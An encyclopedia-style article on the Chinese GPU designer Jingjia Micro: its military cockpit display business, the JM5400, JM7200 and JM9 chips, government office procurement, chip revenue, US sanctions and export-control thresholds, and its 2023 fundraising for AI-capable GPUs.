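# Jingjia Micro and China's domestic GPU development

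## From military aircraft displays to the first JM chip, 2006 to 2016

Changsha Jingjia Microelectronics (景嘉微, or Jingjia Micro) is a Chinese company that designs graphics processing units (GPUs) and builds them into rugged display equipment, mostly for the military. It is based in Changsha, the capital of Hunan province, and its shares trade in Shenzhen under the code 300474. In its first decade, it earned its income mainly from circuit boards that generate the images on cockpit screens. It built these boards around foreign GPUs at first, and later partly around its own chip, the JM5400.

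Jingjia comes up in arguments about AI computing because GPUs are used in both cockpit displays and data centres. GPUs do much of the computation in training large AI models, and Jingjia was for years one of very few Chinese companies that had designed and sold one. The United States restricts sales of the most powerful GPUs to China, and it added Jingjia to its Entity List in 2021. Bradford Waldie's *How Military-Civil Fusion Steps Up China's Semiconductor Industry* (DigiChina, 2022) uses Jingjia as its first example of a wider pattern, in which military orders support a chip company that could not yet survive on the open market while it learns. Jingjia's first ten years fit much of this pattern, though the money came in a different order from the one the argument suggests.

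### From triangles to pixels

A GPU turns the description of a scene into a grid of coloured dots, many times a second. A program on the computer's main processor describes the scene as triangles. The GPU multiplies the coordinates of every corner by a four-by-four table of numbers, which turns the scene to face the viewer and prepares the perspective. This takes sixteen multiplications and twelve additions per corner. The chip then drops the triangles that fall outside the view and works out which pixels the others cover, a step called rasterisation. For each of those pixels, it computes a colour, often by looking it up in a stored image such as a map, and checks whether something nearer already hides it. The finished picture goes into memory called the frame buffer, and a display circuit sends it from there to the screen. For a screen of 1,024 by 768 pixels that refreshes 60 times a second,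 the chip must produce about 47 million pixels a second, not counting those it draws and then covers over.

Most of these sums do not depend on one another, so a GPU can do them side by side on many small arithmetic units, whereas an ordinary processor has a few fast ones. Any other job that splits up in this way can use the same hardware. *GPU的发展历程、未来趋势及研制实践* (熊, 2020), a survey of GPU history, gives the example of Summit, an American supercomputer with about 27,600 Nvidia GPUs (six in each of its 4,608 nodes), which researchers used in early 2020 to look for existing drugs that might work against the new coronavirus. Neural networks suit GPUs for the same reason, since running one mostly means multiplying tables of numbers far larger than four by four.

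An AI accelerator is a chip built or adapted for that multiplication. It may have no rasteriser and no way to drive a screen. Its designers use the space for units that multiply whole blocks of numbers at low precision, for fast memory and for links to neighbouring chips. The big data-centre GPUs are AI accelerators in this sense, despite their name. Small graphics chips such as the JM5400 do related arithmetic, but they are not AI accelerators because they have too few units, too little memory bandwidth and usually no software for the purpose.

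Two trade terms help explain Jingjia's later announcements. The company is fabless, meaning it designs chips and pays a foundry to make them, though it has its own factory for boards and equipment. Chip designers often announce a tape-out, which is when they send a finished design to the foundry to be made for the first time. The first samples come back months later. Engineers then test them, and often find faults and send a corrected design, before volume production and sales can begin.

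### Three classmates and a driver

The company was founded on 5 April 2006, according to a notice about its business licence, *关于完成工商变更登记并换发营业执照的公告* (景嘉微, 2025), which names Zeng Wanhui (曾万辉) as legal representative. By the usual account, Zeng had left a government job in Beijing and returned to Changsha with his wife, Yu Lili. He started the company with Hu Yahua and Rao Xianhong, classmates from the National University of Defense Technology, the Chinese military's leading engineering school. Zeng looked for customers and drew no salary, while Hu handled the software and Rao the hardware for 3,000 yuan a month each. 何 and 彭 (2016), analysts at the broker 财富证券, wrote in *国内军用图像显控龙头企业* that the core team still came mainly from the university.

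Not long after the founding, a research institute commissioned the three to write software for GPUs. 景嘉微's *2023 年度向特定对象发行 A 股股票上市保荐书* (2023), a letter by the bank that sponsored a later share sale, gives a similar starting point, a set of drivers for three families of foreign GPU (the M9, M72 and M96) under the VxWorks operating system. A driver translates an operating system's requests into commands for a particular chip.

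The glossary in 景嘉微's *2019 年年度报告* (2020), its annual report for 2019, identifies the M9 as the Mobility Radeon 9000, a laptop chip from ATI, a Canadian company that now belongs to the American chipmaker AMD. ATI would have written drivers for laptops, but aircraft computers tend to run real-time operating systems, which guarantee a response within a fixed time. One of these is VxWorks, from the American company Wind River. Jingjia's first asset was therefore knowing how to make a North American chip work under an American operating system in Chinese equipment. Writing a driver also teaches an engineer what commands a GPU accepts and what it does with each, which is a fair share of the knowledge needed to design a substitute.

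### The board in the cockpit

The graphics display and control module (图形显控) grew out of the drivers. It is a circuit board that combines data from the aircraft's instruments and sensors and draws the result on the pilot's screens. If the aircraft banks by twenty degrees, the board has to redraw the horizon line at the new angle immediately. In its 2023 letter, Jingjia Micro (景嘉微) describes the module as the "brain" of display processing and as the product it has developed longest and still depends on most. The company also sells reinforced screens, storage units and shock-resistant computers.

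The GPU is the central part of such a board, and for years the Chinese military bought its GPUs abroad. The M9, which ATI developed in 2002, was still the mainstream choice for displays in Chinese military aircraft in 2016, according to 何 and 彭.

Laptop chips are poorly suited to aircraft. Manufacturers produce a chip for a few years, while an aircraft flies for decades, so the buyer must either stockpile chips or redesign the board. Ordinary commercial chips are guaranteed to work from about 0 to 70 degrees Celsius, but military specifications commonly run from -55 to 125. The buyer also has to arrange drivers for unusual operating systems, as Jingjia knew from experience. The DigiChina article names two political concerns, that a foreign government could cut off supply and that foreign chips could compromise the security of military networks. 何 and 彭 added a commercial motive, that having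 its own chip would give Jingjia more bargaining power with ATI. This motive only makes sense if Jingjia expected to keep buying from ATI for some time.

The same circumstances made Jingjia's task unusually easy. Weapons take so long to develop, and stay in service for so long, that their processors are often several generations old, so a designer can replace them without catching up with the state of the art. In 2014 the Changsha company had no hope of matching Nvidia, but it could try to match a laptop chip from 2002. The quantities are also small. Waldie cited a projection that the Chinese military's yearly spending on semiconductors would peak at $853 million, while China as a whole was importing more than $300 billion worth a year.

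### The JM5400

Jingjia taped out the JM5400 in 2014. The most extensive claims for it come from a 2019 report by the stockbroker 长城证券, *景嘉微（300474）公司深度报告*. The broker described the chip as a low-power GPU for generating and displaying graphics in aircraft, ships and vehicles, said it was already in volume production, and called it a full replacement for the M9, M54, M72, M96 and IMX6. These chips differ widely. The M96, ATI's Radeon E4690, is a much later and faster design than the M9, and the i.MX6 is a general-purpose processor with built-in graphics. The JM5400 can replace them all only in the sense that it can draw what a cockpit screen needs, so the list is not evidence that it matches each of them in speed.

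Three years earlier, 何 and 彭 made a smaller claim, based on the company's prospectus, that the JM5400 could partly replace the M9. They also reported that Jingjia would spend some of the money from its share sale on an eighteen-month project to keep improving the JM5400 so that it could replace the M9 in the company's own modules. Since Jingjia was still raising money for this work in 2016, it had not finished the replacement in 2014. Waldie gave an even later date, writing that Jingjia matched the M9's performance only in 2018. He may have meant the JM7200, the company's second chip, which it completed that year. Most likely, Jingjia had a working design in 2014 and gradually adopted it across its boards over the next few years.

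Military approval probably slowed the switch from the M9 to the JM5400. The 2019 annual report's glossary defines 定型 as the procedure by which a state body or the customer tests a new or modified military product against its requirements. A board that passed with an M9 may well have to pass again with a JM5400. The DigiChina article refers to military drones and aircraft in general, without naming the types that carry the chip.

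"First Chinese-designed GPU in volume production for military displays" seems a fair description of the JM5400, though people often call it simply China's first domestic GPU. 长城证券 called it the first Chinese graphics display chip and the first to replace foreign GPUs in military use. *GPU 芯片适配进展良好，有望受益于国产计算机升级浪潮*, a broker's note of 2018, makes a much narrower claim, that Jingjia was the first listed company in China to develop a GPU itself and put it into volume production. 夏 (2019), in *自主可控 GPU龙头企业，军民领域协同发展*, called Jingjia the only company in the country able to develop one. That was almost certainly wrong, because 熊 worked at the 709 Institute, part of a state shipbuilding group, and the survey of mid-2020 draws on the institute's own experience of developing GPUs. None of this shows that anyone developed a GPU before Jingjia did.

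"Domestic" here means that the chip was designed and the design is owned in mainland China. The大 distinction from Taiwan matters because SiS, a Taiwanese company, was selling PC graphics chips in the 1990s. The term does not cover manufacturing, which a fabless company outsources. Waldie argued that Jingjia and SMIC, China's largest foundry, together let China design and produce GPUs for military use, but this does not establish where each JM5400 was made. The term does not cover software either, and boards that ran the new chip under VxWorks still depended on an American company.

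### One customer and a stock market listing

According to 何 and 彭, just before Jingjia went public, more than 85% of its customer base was within one state-owned group, the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), which builds the country's military aircraft. Jingjia's revenue in 2015 was 239 million yuan, up 17.1% from 2014. Graphics display products brought in 204 million yuan, or 85.5%, and small specialised radars 22.6 million, or 9.4%. Everything else made up only about 5%, so sales of the JM5400 as a separate chip can hardly have mattered, and any revenue from it came from boards that contained it.

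The boards were very profitable. Graphics products had a gross margin of 76.2% after direct production costs, and the company made a net profit of 89 million yuan, about 37% of revenue. Volumes were tiny. Jingjia could make 1,500 sets of equipment a year and wanted to raise that to 4,000. If the plant ran at full capacity, revenue was roughly 160,000 yuan a set. At such prices, a company can afford to design a GPU that it will use only in the thousands, a volume at which a maker of laptop chips would suffer ruinous losses.

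Jingjia's history differs a little from Waldie's account of military contracts as a lifeline for chip companies that are not yet competitive. Jingjia was financially comfortable in 2015 from selling boards in a market where foreign GPUs were still the norm. Board sales paid for the chip, so the military supported the GPU mostly by being a rich and loyal customer for the boards. Dependence on that buyer was the obvious weakness, and 何 and 彭 listed it as one of their two risks, along with a fall in military spending. The dependence was still strong at the end of 2018. Citing the annual report, 银河证券's *JM7200 显卡将获首个民品订单，军用及民用产品有望迎来双增长* (2019) noted that AVIC owed 86% of the money customers had yet to pay Jingjia, and a state electronics group owed nearly 6%.

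Jingjia offered 33.5 million new shares, a quarter of the enlarged company, at 13.64 yuan each, according to 景嘉微's *首次公开发行股票并在创业板上市发行公告* (2016), the official announcement of 21 March. It expected to raise 457 million yuan, or 394 million after costs, for a new research and production base, the graphics chip project and working capital. Institutional investors applied for 1,417 times the shares on offer to them, more because of the low price than any enthusiasm for the JM5400. 何 and 彭 had calculated beforehand that 13.64 yuan was the lowest price that would cover the company's plans, and they thought the shares were worth 31 to 39 yuan. The median bid was exactly 13.64 yuan, which valued Jingjia at 21 times its 2015 earnings. The four companies that the underwriter chose for comparison traded at between 57 and 222 times their 2014 earnings. Jingjia's shares began trading on 31 March 2016 on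 ChiNext, the Shenzhen exchange's board for younger companies, according to the stock-data page *Jingjia Micro*.

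## The JM7200 and JM9 in government office computers, 2017 to 2023

After its listing, Jingjia began to sell GPUs as separate products, mainly to makers of computers for Chinese government offices. Its second chip, the JM7200, went into these computers in large numbers in 2021. The next family, the JM9, came late, and its first chip had less than a fifth of the peak speed that the company had planned for the family's top model. Chip revenue grew tenfold between 2019 and 2021, then fell by more than three-quarters by 2023.

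### Who has to buy

Xinchuang (信创, roughly "innovation in applying information technology") is China's programme to replace foreign computer hardware and software in government and key industries. Party and government offices went first, followed by state-owned companies. The companies plan to finish replacing their equipment, including chips, by 2027, according to Jingjia Micro's July 2023 share prospectus. Private companies and households can still buy Intel, AMD and Nvidia products, so sales of a Xinchuang product in any year depend mostly on how many computers the state replaces that year. At the end of 2019, the broker China Securities expected government offices to carry out 30% of their replacements in 2020, 50% in 2021 and 20% in 2022.

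Buyers choose from products that have passed official tests of security and of independence from foreign suppliers. For most of this period, the authorities kept the lists of approved products private. In December 2023, a state testing centre began publishing results, starting with processors, operating systems and databases. The first published list had no category for GPUs, so a GPU maker could reach this market by persuading a computer maker to build its chip into a machine that offices could buy.

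### Fitting a GPU into a Chinese computer

Most Intel processors have a built-in GPU, so an ordinary office computer has no separate graphics chip. This is largely why Intel held between 60% and 72% of the PC GPU market from 2020 to 2022, a range Jingjia Micro cited from Jon Peddie Research. Many of the Chinese processors in Xinchuang desktops, including those of Phytium and Huawei's Kunpeng line, had no built-in GPU, so those computers needed a separate graphics chip even for basic office work.

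A graphics card made for an Intel computer will not work in one of these machines without changes to its software. Phytium and Kunpeng processors use the Arm instruction set and Loongson has its own, so none of them can run a driver compiled for Intel. The usual operating systems, Kylin and UOS, are versions of Linux, and part of a graphics driver has to match the Linux kernel that loads it. Three makes of processor and two operating systems give six combinations to build and test, and different versions add more. The card may also fail at power-on, when the computer's firmware has to display a picture before the operating system loads, because the small program that graphics cards normally carry for this is written for Intel-compatible processors.

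Jingjia finished developing the JM7200 in August 2018 and then spent much of its effort making the chip compatible with other companies' products. By the end of 2020 it had adapted the chip to the main Chinese processors and operating systems, according to 景嘉微's *2020 年年度报告* (2021). More than ten computer makers, including Great Wall, Lenovo and Tongfang, were working with Jingjia and testing the chip. Jingjia had also exchanged compatibility certificates with suppliers of firmware, operating systems and mapping software. It had started out writing drivers for other companies' GPUs, so it was better prepared for this work than most chip designers would have been.

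By the usual account, the JM7200 was a 28-nanometre chip that ran at about 1.2 GHz, had 4 GB of DDR3 memory and performed close to the level of the GeForce GT 640, a cheap Nvidia card from 2012. That was plenty for office work. A 1,920 by 1,080 screen refreshing 60 times a second needs about 124 million pixels a second, under three times as many as the cockpit screen in the earlier example. At four bytes a pixel, that is about half a gigabyte of data a second. Most of a text document or spreadsheet also stays the same between refreshes, so the chip has little to redraw. Civil servants would notice that it was slower than a current Nvidia card if they opened a large 3D model, but few of them do.

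### The JM9, from plan to product

The plan for the JM9 was far more ambitious. The graphics analyst Jon Peddie, in *Jingjia Micro JM9000 series GPUs*, traced it to August 2019, when Jingjia projected that a 28-nanometre design would compete with two Nvidia gaming cards from 2016, the GTX 1050 and the faster, more expensive GTX 1080. The JM9231 would match the GTX 1050, while a second chip, the JM9271, would match the GTX 1080 and use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory chips beside the GPU and is now standard in AI accelerators.

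In December 2018, Jingjia raised 1,088 million yuan in a private placement with China's national chip fund and an investment company from Hunan. It set aside 872 million yuan of it for the chip project that became the JM9.

The schedule still slipped. Jingjia had first expected to release the cards in 2020, according to the hardware site TechPowerUp. At the end of that year, according to its annual report, the company had only "initially" completed the back-end design, in which engineers turn a chip's logic into a physical layout. In mid-September 2021, it announced that the new chip had completed tape-out and packaging. Peddie pointed out that Jingjia had not finished testing the chip, and that it was neither in production nor on sale.

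That December, Jingjia announced that preliminary tests were complete and published the chip's specifications. Wilson, in *Chinese GPU Maker, Jing Jiawei, commences JM9 chip production*, reported that the company was in contact with selected customers and would work with them on debugging and optimisation over the coming year. His figures for the released chip are listed below, beside TechPowerUp's for the planned ones.

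| | JM9231 (planned) | JM9271 (planned) | First JM9 chip (released) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak rate | 2 TFLOPS | 8 TFLOPS | 1.5 TFLOPS |
| Memory | 8 GB GDDR5 | 16 GB HBM | 8 GB |
| Power | 150 W | 200 W | 30 W |
| Nvidia card it was meant to match | GTX 1050 | GTX 1080 | – |

The released chip is close to the planned JM9231 in speed and much slower than the JM9271. Surprisingly, its specifications imply about four times as much arithmetic per watt as the JM9231's. A newer manufacturing process would explain part of the gain, and TechLife's *The Second Graphics Processing Chip Of Jingjiawei Jm9 Series Completes The Streaming* gives the process as 14 nanometres. ("Streaming" is a mistranslation of the Chinese for tape-out.) Part of the gain may also come from comparing the power consumption of a chip with that of a whole card. All these numbers are Jingjia's own, and none is a measured result.

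The same article sensibly compares the new chip with the GTX 1050, at 1.5 TFLOPS against 1.733 and 32 billion pixels a second against 36. Yet the headline of TweakTown's *Jing Jiawei JM9* said that the chip "keeps up with GeForce GTX 1080", while the text described an entry-level product. The mistake arose because Jingjia's tape-out announcement referred only to the "JM9 series", and readers filled in the details from the 2019 plan. A broker's note of 15 September 2021, *JM9 系列流片完成，全新市场空间有望打开*, cited the JM9271's 8 TFLOPS in discussing the tape-out, and suggested that its performance might match or exceed the GTX 1080's. TechPowerUp also presented the tape-out as covering both planned models. By the time the real specifications appeared, the JM9 already had a reputation as a rival to the GTX 1080.

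Wilson noticed the gap between the JM9 and the GTX 1080 but overstated it. He listed the GTX 1080 at 11.3 TFLOPS, which is the figure for the larger GTX 1080 Ti. The GTX 1080 reaches about 8.9 TFLOPS, roughly six times the rate of the JM9.

On 18 May 2022, Jingjia announced that a second JM9 chip had completed tape-out and packaging but, like the first when it was announced, had not completed testing or begun sales. This second chip was probably not the missing JM9271. In July 2023, after both chips were finished, Jingjia told investors that its existing GPUs could not fully meet the growing demand for image quality and computing power, and asked them to fund one that could.

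The accounts fit this reading. When Jingjia closed the JM9 project in August 2022, it had spent only 275 million of the 872 million yuan, and it moved the rest into working capital. It attributed the saving to tighter control of spending on equipment, trial production and bought-in designs. That may explain some of it, but companies rarely save 68% of a budget this way. A simpler explanation is that a 30-watt chip with no HBM costs much less to develop than the planned chip.

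### What 8 TFLOPS would have required

A GPU's peak rate follows from two numbers:

peak rate = 2 × arithmetic units × clock speed

Each unit can multiply two numbers and add a third in one clock cycle, which counts as two operations. The JM9271 was to run at 1.8 GHz or more, so 8 TFLOPS would have needed 8 trillion ÷ (2 × 1.8 billion), or about 2,200 units. The GTX 1080 has 2,560. The JM9231, with 2 TFLOPS at 1.5 GHz, would have needed about 670.

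Wilson gave no clock speed for the released chip. If it runs at the 1.5 GHz planned for the JM9231, it needs 500 arithmetic units to reach 1.5 TFLOPS; at 1 GHz, it needs 750. Either way, it has at most about a third of the arithmetic units planned for the JM9271, so better software could not make it match the JM9271.

Real programs rarely get near the peak, mostly because the units have to wait for data. The released chip can move 128 gigabytes a second to and from its memory, which is 32 billion four-byte numbers. To keep the units busy, a program must do about 47 operations on every number it fetches. A program that only adds two long lists together reads two numbers and writes one for each addition, so the memory limits it to under 11 billion additions a second, less than 1% of the peak. Drawing a 3D scene gets closer to the peak because the chip can reuse data held near the units. Moving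 windows around a desktop is nearly all copying, so the TFLOPS figure hardly matters there.

The driver can waste even more, because it runs on the main processor and prepares each drawing command before the GPU receives it. If this takes ten microseconds a command (an invented but plausible figure), a technical drawing with 5,000 separate parts takes 50 milliseconds to prepare, so the screen updates at most 20 times a second, however fast the GPU is. The driver also determines which programs can use the chip. The released JM9 supports the open standards OpenGL 4.5 for graphics and OpenCL 2.0 for general calculation, but Wilson found no mention of DirectX, the Microsoft system that most PC games use. Missing DirectX support would be a serious fault in a gaming card, but it matters little in government offices, where the computers run a kind of Linux.

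### Chip sales, 2019 to 2024

Jingjia reports chip revenue separately from revenue from the military boards that contain its chips. The figures for 2019 and 2020 come from the 2020 annual report, and those for 2021 and 2022 come from the 2023 prospectus. The 2024 figure and its growth rate come from the chip-industry news site Laoyaoba, which took them from that year's annual report. The 2023 figure is calculated from those two numbers.

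| Year | Chip revenue, million yuan | Change | Share of company revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 43.8 | – | 8% |
| 2020 | 72.3 | +65% | 11% |
| 2021 | 446.5 | +517% | 41% |
| 2022 | 260.1 | −42% | 23% |
| 2023 | about 101 | about −61% | about 14% |
| 2024 | 135 | +34% | 29% |

The JM7200 and its variants drove the jump in chip revenue in 2021. Chip revenue was 214 million yuan in the first six months, nearly half the year's total, and the JM9 had not yet completed tape-out. The stockbroker's report *GPU 放量驱动业绩高增，预计 22 年高增态势延续* (缪, 潘 and 张, 2022) attributes the growth mainly to Xinchuang. Office chips also made Jingjia less dependent on its largest military customers for a while. According to the prospectus, its five biggest customers brought in 83% of revenue in 2020 and 71% in 2021.

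Chips sold in much larger numbers than cockpit boards, at lower prices and margins. In 2020, they earned a gross margin of 34%, against 77% for graphics display products. The company sold 1.7 million items of all kinds in 2022, and nearly all of these must have been chips, since it sells boards and radars only in the thousands. Their average price comes to about 150 yuan. Some may have been cheap microcontrollers, in which case the average GPU cost more, but still far less than equipment at 160,000 yuan a set.

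Jingjia Micro blamed the fall in 2022 on the wider economy and weak demand from customers. It gave the same explanation for the first quarter of 2023, when chips brought in 9.1 million yuan, and added that average profits at listed Chinese chip designers had fallen 93% from a year earlier. That comparison is weaker than it looks because many of those companies supply phones and household electronics, where a bad economy cuts sales directly, whereas Jingjia's office chips depended on a state replacement programme.

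The programme's timetable explains more. Jingjia earned 9% of its 2020–2022 chip revenue in the first year, 57% in the second and 33% in the third. China Securities had expected the programme's schedule to be 30%, 50% and 20%. Allowing for a slow start, the two patterns are similar, and a supplier should expect sales to drop after 2021 when most of its customers have just replaced their computers. Jingjia seems not to have expected a quick recovery. It bought 438 million yuan of chips and wafers in 2021, 223 million in 2022 and under 6 million in the first quarter of 2023.

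The procurement cycle cannot fully explain the fall in Jingjia's chip revenue, though. State-owned companies were supposed to take over as buyers, with a 2027 deadline, but in 2024 chip revenue was still only 30% of its 2021 level. By then the company had launched a newer family, the JM11, so the JM9 may have contributed little even to the rise in 2024.

Competition probably accounts for part of the shortfall. Two other Chinese companies, Innosilicon and Moore Threads, launched graphics cards within months of the JM9's release. In 2022, Loongson built its own GPU into the companion chip for its processors, so computers with that chip no longer need a JM7200. The prospectus warned of stronger competition but did not say how many orders Jingjia had lost or to whom.

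The JM7200's age is a weaker explanation for 2022, because office work had hardly become more demanding in a year. It mattered more afterwards, because banks, power companies and railways run a wider range of software than government offices, and Jingjia was relying on the JM9 to serve them. In July 2023 the company reported that it had shipped the JM9 in volume and that several customers had accepted deliveries, but it described the chip's use in government, telecoms, energy, finance and rail as pilot projects. When it raised the money for the JM9 in 2018, it forecast that the project would eventually earn an average net profit of 273 million yuan a year, which is more than its revenue from all chips in 2022.

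## US sanctions, new capital and a first AI product, 2021 to 2024

In December 2021, the same month Jingjia published the JM9's specifications, the US government put the company on its Entity List. Over the next three years, Jingjia raised 3.8 billion yuan to develop faster GPUs and announced its first product for AI computing. By the end of 2025, it had spent less than 1% of the money and had not reported separate sales for the AI product.

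### The listing of December 2021

The US Commerce Department added Jingjia and 36 other organisations to its Entity List on 17 December 2021. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2021) groups Jingjia with Aerosun, Fujian Torch Electron and Inner Mongolia First Machinery, and gives "their support of China's military modernization" as the reason for listing all four. The department cited no particular product or sale, but the description fits a company that relied on selling cockpit displays for military aircraft. Exporters need a licence to send Jingjia any item covered by US export rules, with no exceptions, and officials review applications with a "presumption of denial", meaning that they refuse by default.

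Caixin wrongly attributed all 34 Chinese additions to alleged support for Iran in its headline, *U.S. Blacklists 34 More Chinese Entities for Alleged Support to Iran* (2021). Only nine of the 34 entries belong to the groups that the department accused of supplying Iran, and Jingjia's is not one of them. Lucero (2021) correctly gave the military reason in *Chinese electronics, marine, biotech entities blacklisted by US Commerce*.

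Six months before the Commerce Department's listing, on 3 June 2021, President Biden signed Executive Order 14032, which designated Jingjia as part of China's military-industrial complex. Another common account wrongly dates this designation to three months before the listing and attributes it to the US Treasury, which administers the order. The order's annex named 59 companies, including all four in Jingjia's group, which probably explains why the Commerce Department dealt with them together. The order bars Americans from trading in the listed companies' shares, according to Thompson Hine's *OFAC Identifies Eight Chinese Companies as Chinese Military Industrial Complex Companies* (2021), a law firm's note on eight companies that the Treasury added on 16 December. Jingjia lost some potential shareholders as a result, but its supplies were not affected.

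### What a listed chip designer loses

A fabless company relies on other firms for almost everything except design, and even for design it needs outside software. Nearly all designers of large chips use tools from Synopsys, Cadence or Siemens EDA, which develop much of this software in the United States. The tools produce the chip's physical layout and check it against the foundry's rules. Customers usually license them for a few years at a time. A company newly added to the US Entity List can often keep using the tools it has until the licence expires, but without updates or support. Chinese suppliers such as Empyrean sell substitutes, but in 2021 these did not cover every step in designing an advanced digital chip.

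Designers also license finished blocks of circuitry, such as the parts of a GPU that communicate with its memory and with the main processor. American companies own many of these blocks. A block usually works only on the manufacturing process it was designed for, so a company that changes foundry may have to license or design new ones. Jingjia was less exposed than a newcomer would have been. In its July 2023 prospectus, the company listed interface circuits and video processing among the technologies it had developed itself.

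The effect on manufacturing was less clear at first. US export rules always cover American goods, but they cover a wafer made in Taiwan on American machines only under a special provision. Such a provision had applied to Huawei since 2020 and cut off Huawei's access to the Taiwanese foundry TSMC. The December 2021 listing included no such provision for Jingjia.

Memory was the easiest of the four to replace, at least for office graphics cards. Micron is American and needs a licence to supply a listed company, but Samsung and SK Hynix are Korean, and distributors sell ordinary memory chips by the million. High-bandwidth memory, which the planned JM9271 would have needed, was harder to replace. In 2021 only those three companies made it in volume, and in December 2024 the United States restricted its sale to the whole of China.

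### The chip rules of 2022 and 2023

In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales of the fastest AI chips to China, whoever the buyer was. The rules also stop foreign foundries from making such chips for Chinese designers without a licence, and this is how they could affect Jingjia. A chip's performance score under the rules comes from a simple calculation:

score = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

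The 2022 rule covered chips that scored 4,800 or more and could also exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips. Nvidia responded with versions of its chips with slower links. In October 2023 the department dropped the link-speed condition and extended the rule to some chips with scores as low as 1,600, depending on their performance per square millimetre of silicon.

| Chip | Peak rate | Score |
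|---|---|---|
| First JM9 chip (released) | 1.5 TFLOPS, 32-bit | 48 |
| JM9271 (planned) | 8 TFLOPS, 32-bit | 256 |
| Nvidia A100 (2020) | 312 TFLOPS, 16-bit | 4,992 |

The JM9 scores 1% of the 2022 limit and 3% of the lowest 2023 limit, and even the JM9271 would have been far below both. The thresholds therefore did not hold back any of Jingjia's graphics chips of the period, but they matter for the AI chips that the company wanted to make next. A score of 1,600 corresponds to 100 TFLOPS on 16-bit numbers, about a third of the A100's speed, so a competitive data-centre chip would almost certainly exceed it.

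The department also attached a "footnote 4" to the existing Entity List entries of 28 organisations, including Jingjia, which created a more immediate problem for the company. For these organisations, the licence requirement extends to foreign-made goods if the factory used certain American technology or machines, as practically every advanced foundry does. The rule applies to chips of any speed, so since October 2022 TSMC has needed a US licence to make even an office graphics chip for Jingjia. The Chinese foundry SMIC is legally bound by the same rule, but American officials have little means of checking what one Chinese company makes for another.

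### "No material effect"

When the Commerce Department listed Jingjia, the company said there would be no material effect on its operations. In its 2023 prospectus, the company made a narrower claim. It said the listing would not seriously harm sales but did put "certain limits" on access to American goods, software and technology, and that it was responding with Chinese substitutes and its own designs. The claim about sales is true but tells investors very little, since all of Jingjia's customers are in China and a US export rule cannot stop them buying. The company also warned that tighter sanctions could "further" affect support from equipment makers and owners of licensed designs, and could delay new products and moves to better manufacturing processes. The word "further" suggests that the listing had already had some effect.

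Jingjia had plenty of stock, however. In 2020, a year before the listing, it bought 347 million yuan of chips and wafers, nearly five times its chip revenue that year, though some went into its boards. It bought even more in 2021. It may have feared sanctions or the worldwide chip shortage, or expected more orders from government offices. It still had a surplus years later. According to 景嘉微's *2025年年度报告* (2026), the company sold about 730,000 items of all kinds in 2024 and had 793,000 left at the end of the year. At the end of 2025 it had 702,000 left, almost exactly as many as it had sold that year. By then it had written off 135 million yuan of an inventory that had cost 635 million, because it no longer expected to recover the full cost.

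A company with a year's sales in stock can lose its foundry without customers noticing, so the lack of a visible shortage is weak evidence that the listing was harmless. New products are better evidence of its effect. The annual report lists a 2022 version of the JM9 that allows a "100%" domestically controlled solution, which suggests that Jingjia had begun to remove foreign suppliers. The next family, the JM11, was still being delivered in small batches at the end of 2025, four years after the first JM9. That interval alone does not prove that the listing caused a delay, because Jingjia also took four years to get from the JM5400 to the JM7200, well before any sanctions.

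### From the chip fund to the 2023 placement

The Chinese state had been a shareholder in Jingjia since December 2018, when its national chip fund bought shares in the private placement that paid for the JM9. In March 2023 the fund held 8.08% of the company, making it the second-largest shareholder after Yu Lili, the co-founder's wife, who held 29.32%. An executive of Sino IC Capital, which manages the fund, has sat on Jingjia's board since January 2022.

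On 31 May 2023 Jingjia's board approved a new placement of up to 4.2 billion yuan, almost four times what the company had raised in 2018. The prospectus uses the sanctions to argue for the placement, describing a market in which Nvidia and AMD could no longer sell their best chips to China and domestic companies urgently needed to build their own supply chain. It also lists Jingjia with Hygon and Cambricon among China's "leading AI chip companies" that the United States had sanctioned, although Jingjia had not yet announced a product made for AI.

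The money was for two projects. The larger, with a total cost of 3.78 billion yuan, was to develop "high-performance general-purpose GPUs" and bring them to market. Jingjia later described two models, one for graphics workstations and cloud rendering and the other for training and running AI models. The plan included a packaging and testing line for Jingjia's exclusive use, which it would build with an outside packaging company. Jingjia wanted this line partly for chiplets, small pieces of silicon that are combined in one package to do the work of a large one. Chiplets allow a designer to get more performance from an older manufacturing process, and Jingjia presented them as a way around China's lack of access to the newest processes.

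The other project was a 964 million yuan research centre for GPU architecture. According to the company's list, as relayed by Laoyaoba, its subjects are the design of computing cores, libraries of common calculations, drivers, and a compiler, which translates software into a chip's own instructions. The last three are software. AI developers mostly write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, which the prospectus describes as close to a monopoly, so a fast chip without comparable software would be hard to sell.

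The company warned in its prospectus that a chip might be obsolete by the time it was finished. It also calculated that the two projects would add as much as 353 million yuan a year in depreciation and similar charges, more than it earned from all its chips in 2022.

In July 2023 Jingjia cut its fundraising target to 3.97 billion yuan, because Chinese rules required it to deduct 227 million yuan that it had put, or planned to put, into financial investments. It did not sell the shares until October 2024, when it sold 63,986,969 at 59.91 yuan each and received 3.83 billion yuan, according to a June 2026 company notice. Jingjia cut the research centre's budget by 147 million yuan to cover the entire remaining shortfall.

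Twenty investors bought the shares. The largest was Rao Xianhong, a co-founder, who paid 700 million yuan for 11.7 million shares. The national chip fund did not take part.

### What happened to the money

By the end of 2025, fourteen months after the money arrived, Jingjia had spent 18 million yuan of it, or 0.47%. It spent 4.4 million on the GPU project and 13.6 million on the research centre. In October 2025 the company approved putting up to 2.98 billion yuan of the idle cash into short-term financial products.

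These figures somewhat understate the work, because Jingjia may pay for the projects from its ordinary funds first and repay itself later from the proceeds. It also describes both GPU models as in development. But it repaid itself only 10 million yuan in 2025, and its total research spending fell by 15% to 281 million yuan in 2024, the year of the placement. Both projects are due in September 2028. To use the GPU project's budget by then, Jingjia would have to spend about 92 million yuan a month on it from January 2026. In 2025 it spent about 36 million yuan a month on research for all its products. Equipment and the packaging line may account for much of the difference, but Jingjia would still have to spend much faster.

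Most of the changes since the sale concern which part of the company does the work. The GPU project was originally assigned to Jingmei, the chip subsidiary in Changsha. Jingjia Micro, the parent company, joined the project in November 2024, and in January 2025 it added Jinzhiyuan, a subsidiary in the eastern city of Wuxi that was already responsible for the research centre. The June 2026 notice allows further loans of up to 900 million yuan from the proceeds, of which 700 million would go to Jinzhiyuan. This is the first sign of spending on the scale the plan requires, though lending money to a subsidiary does not mean that it has been spent on a chip.

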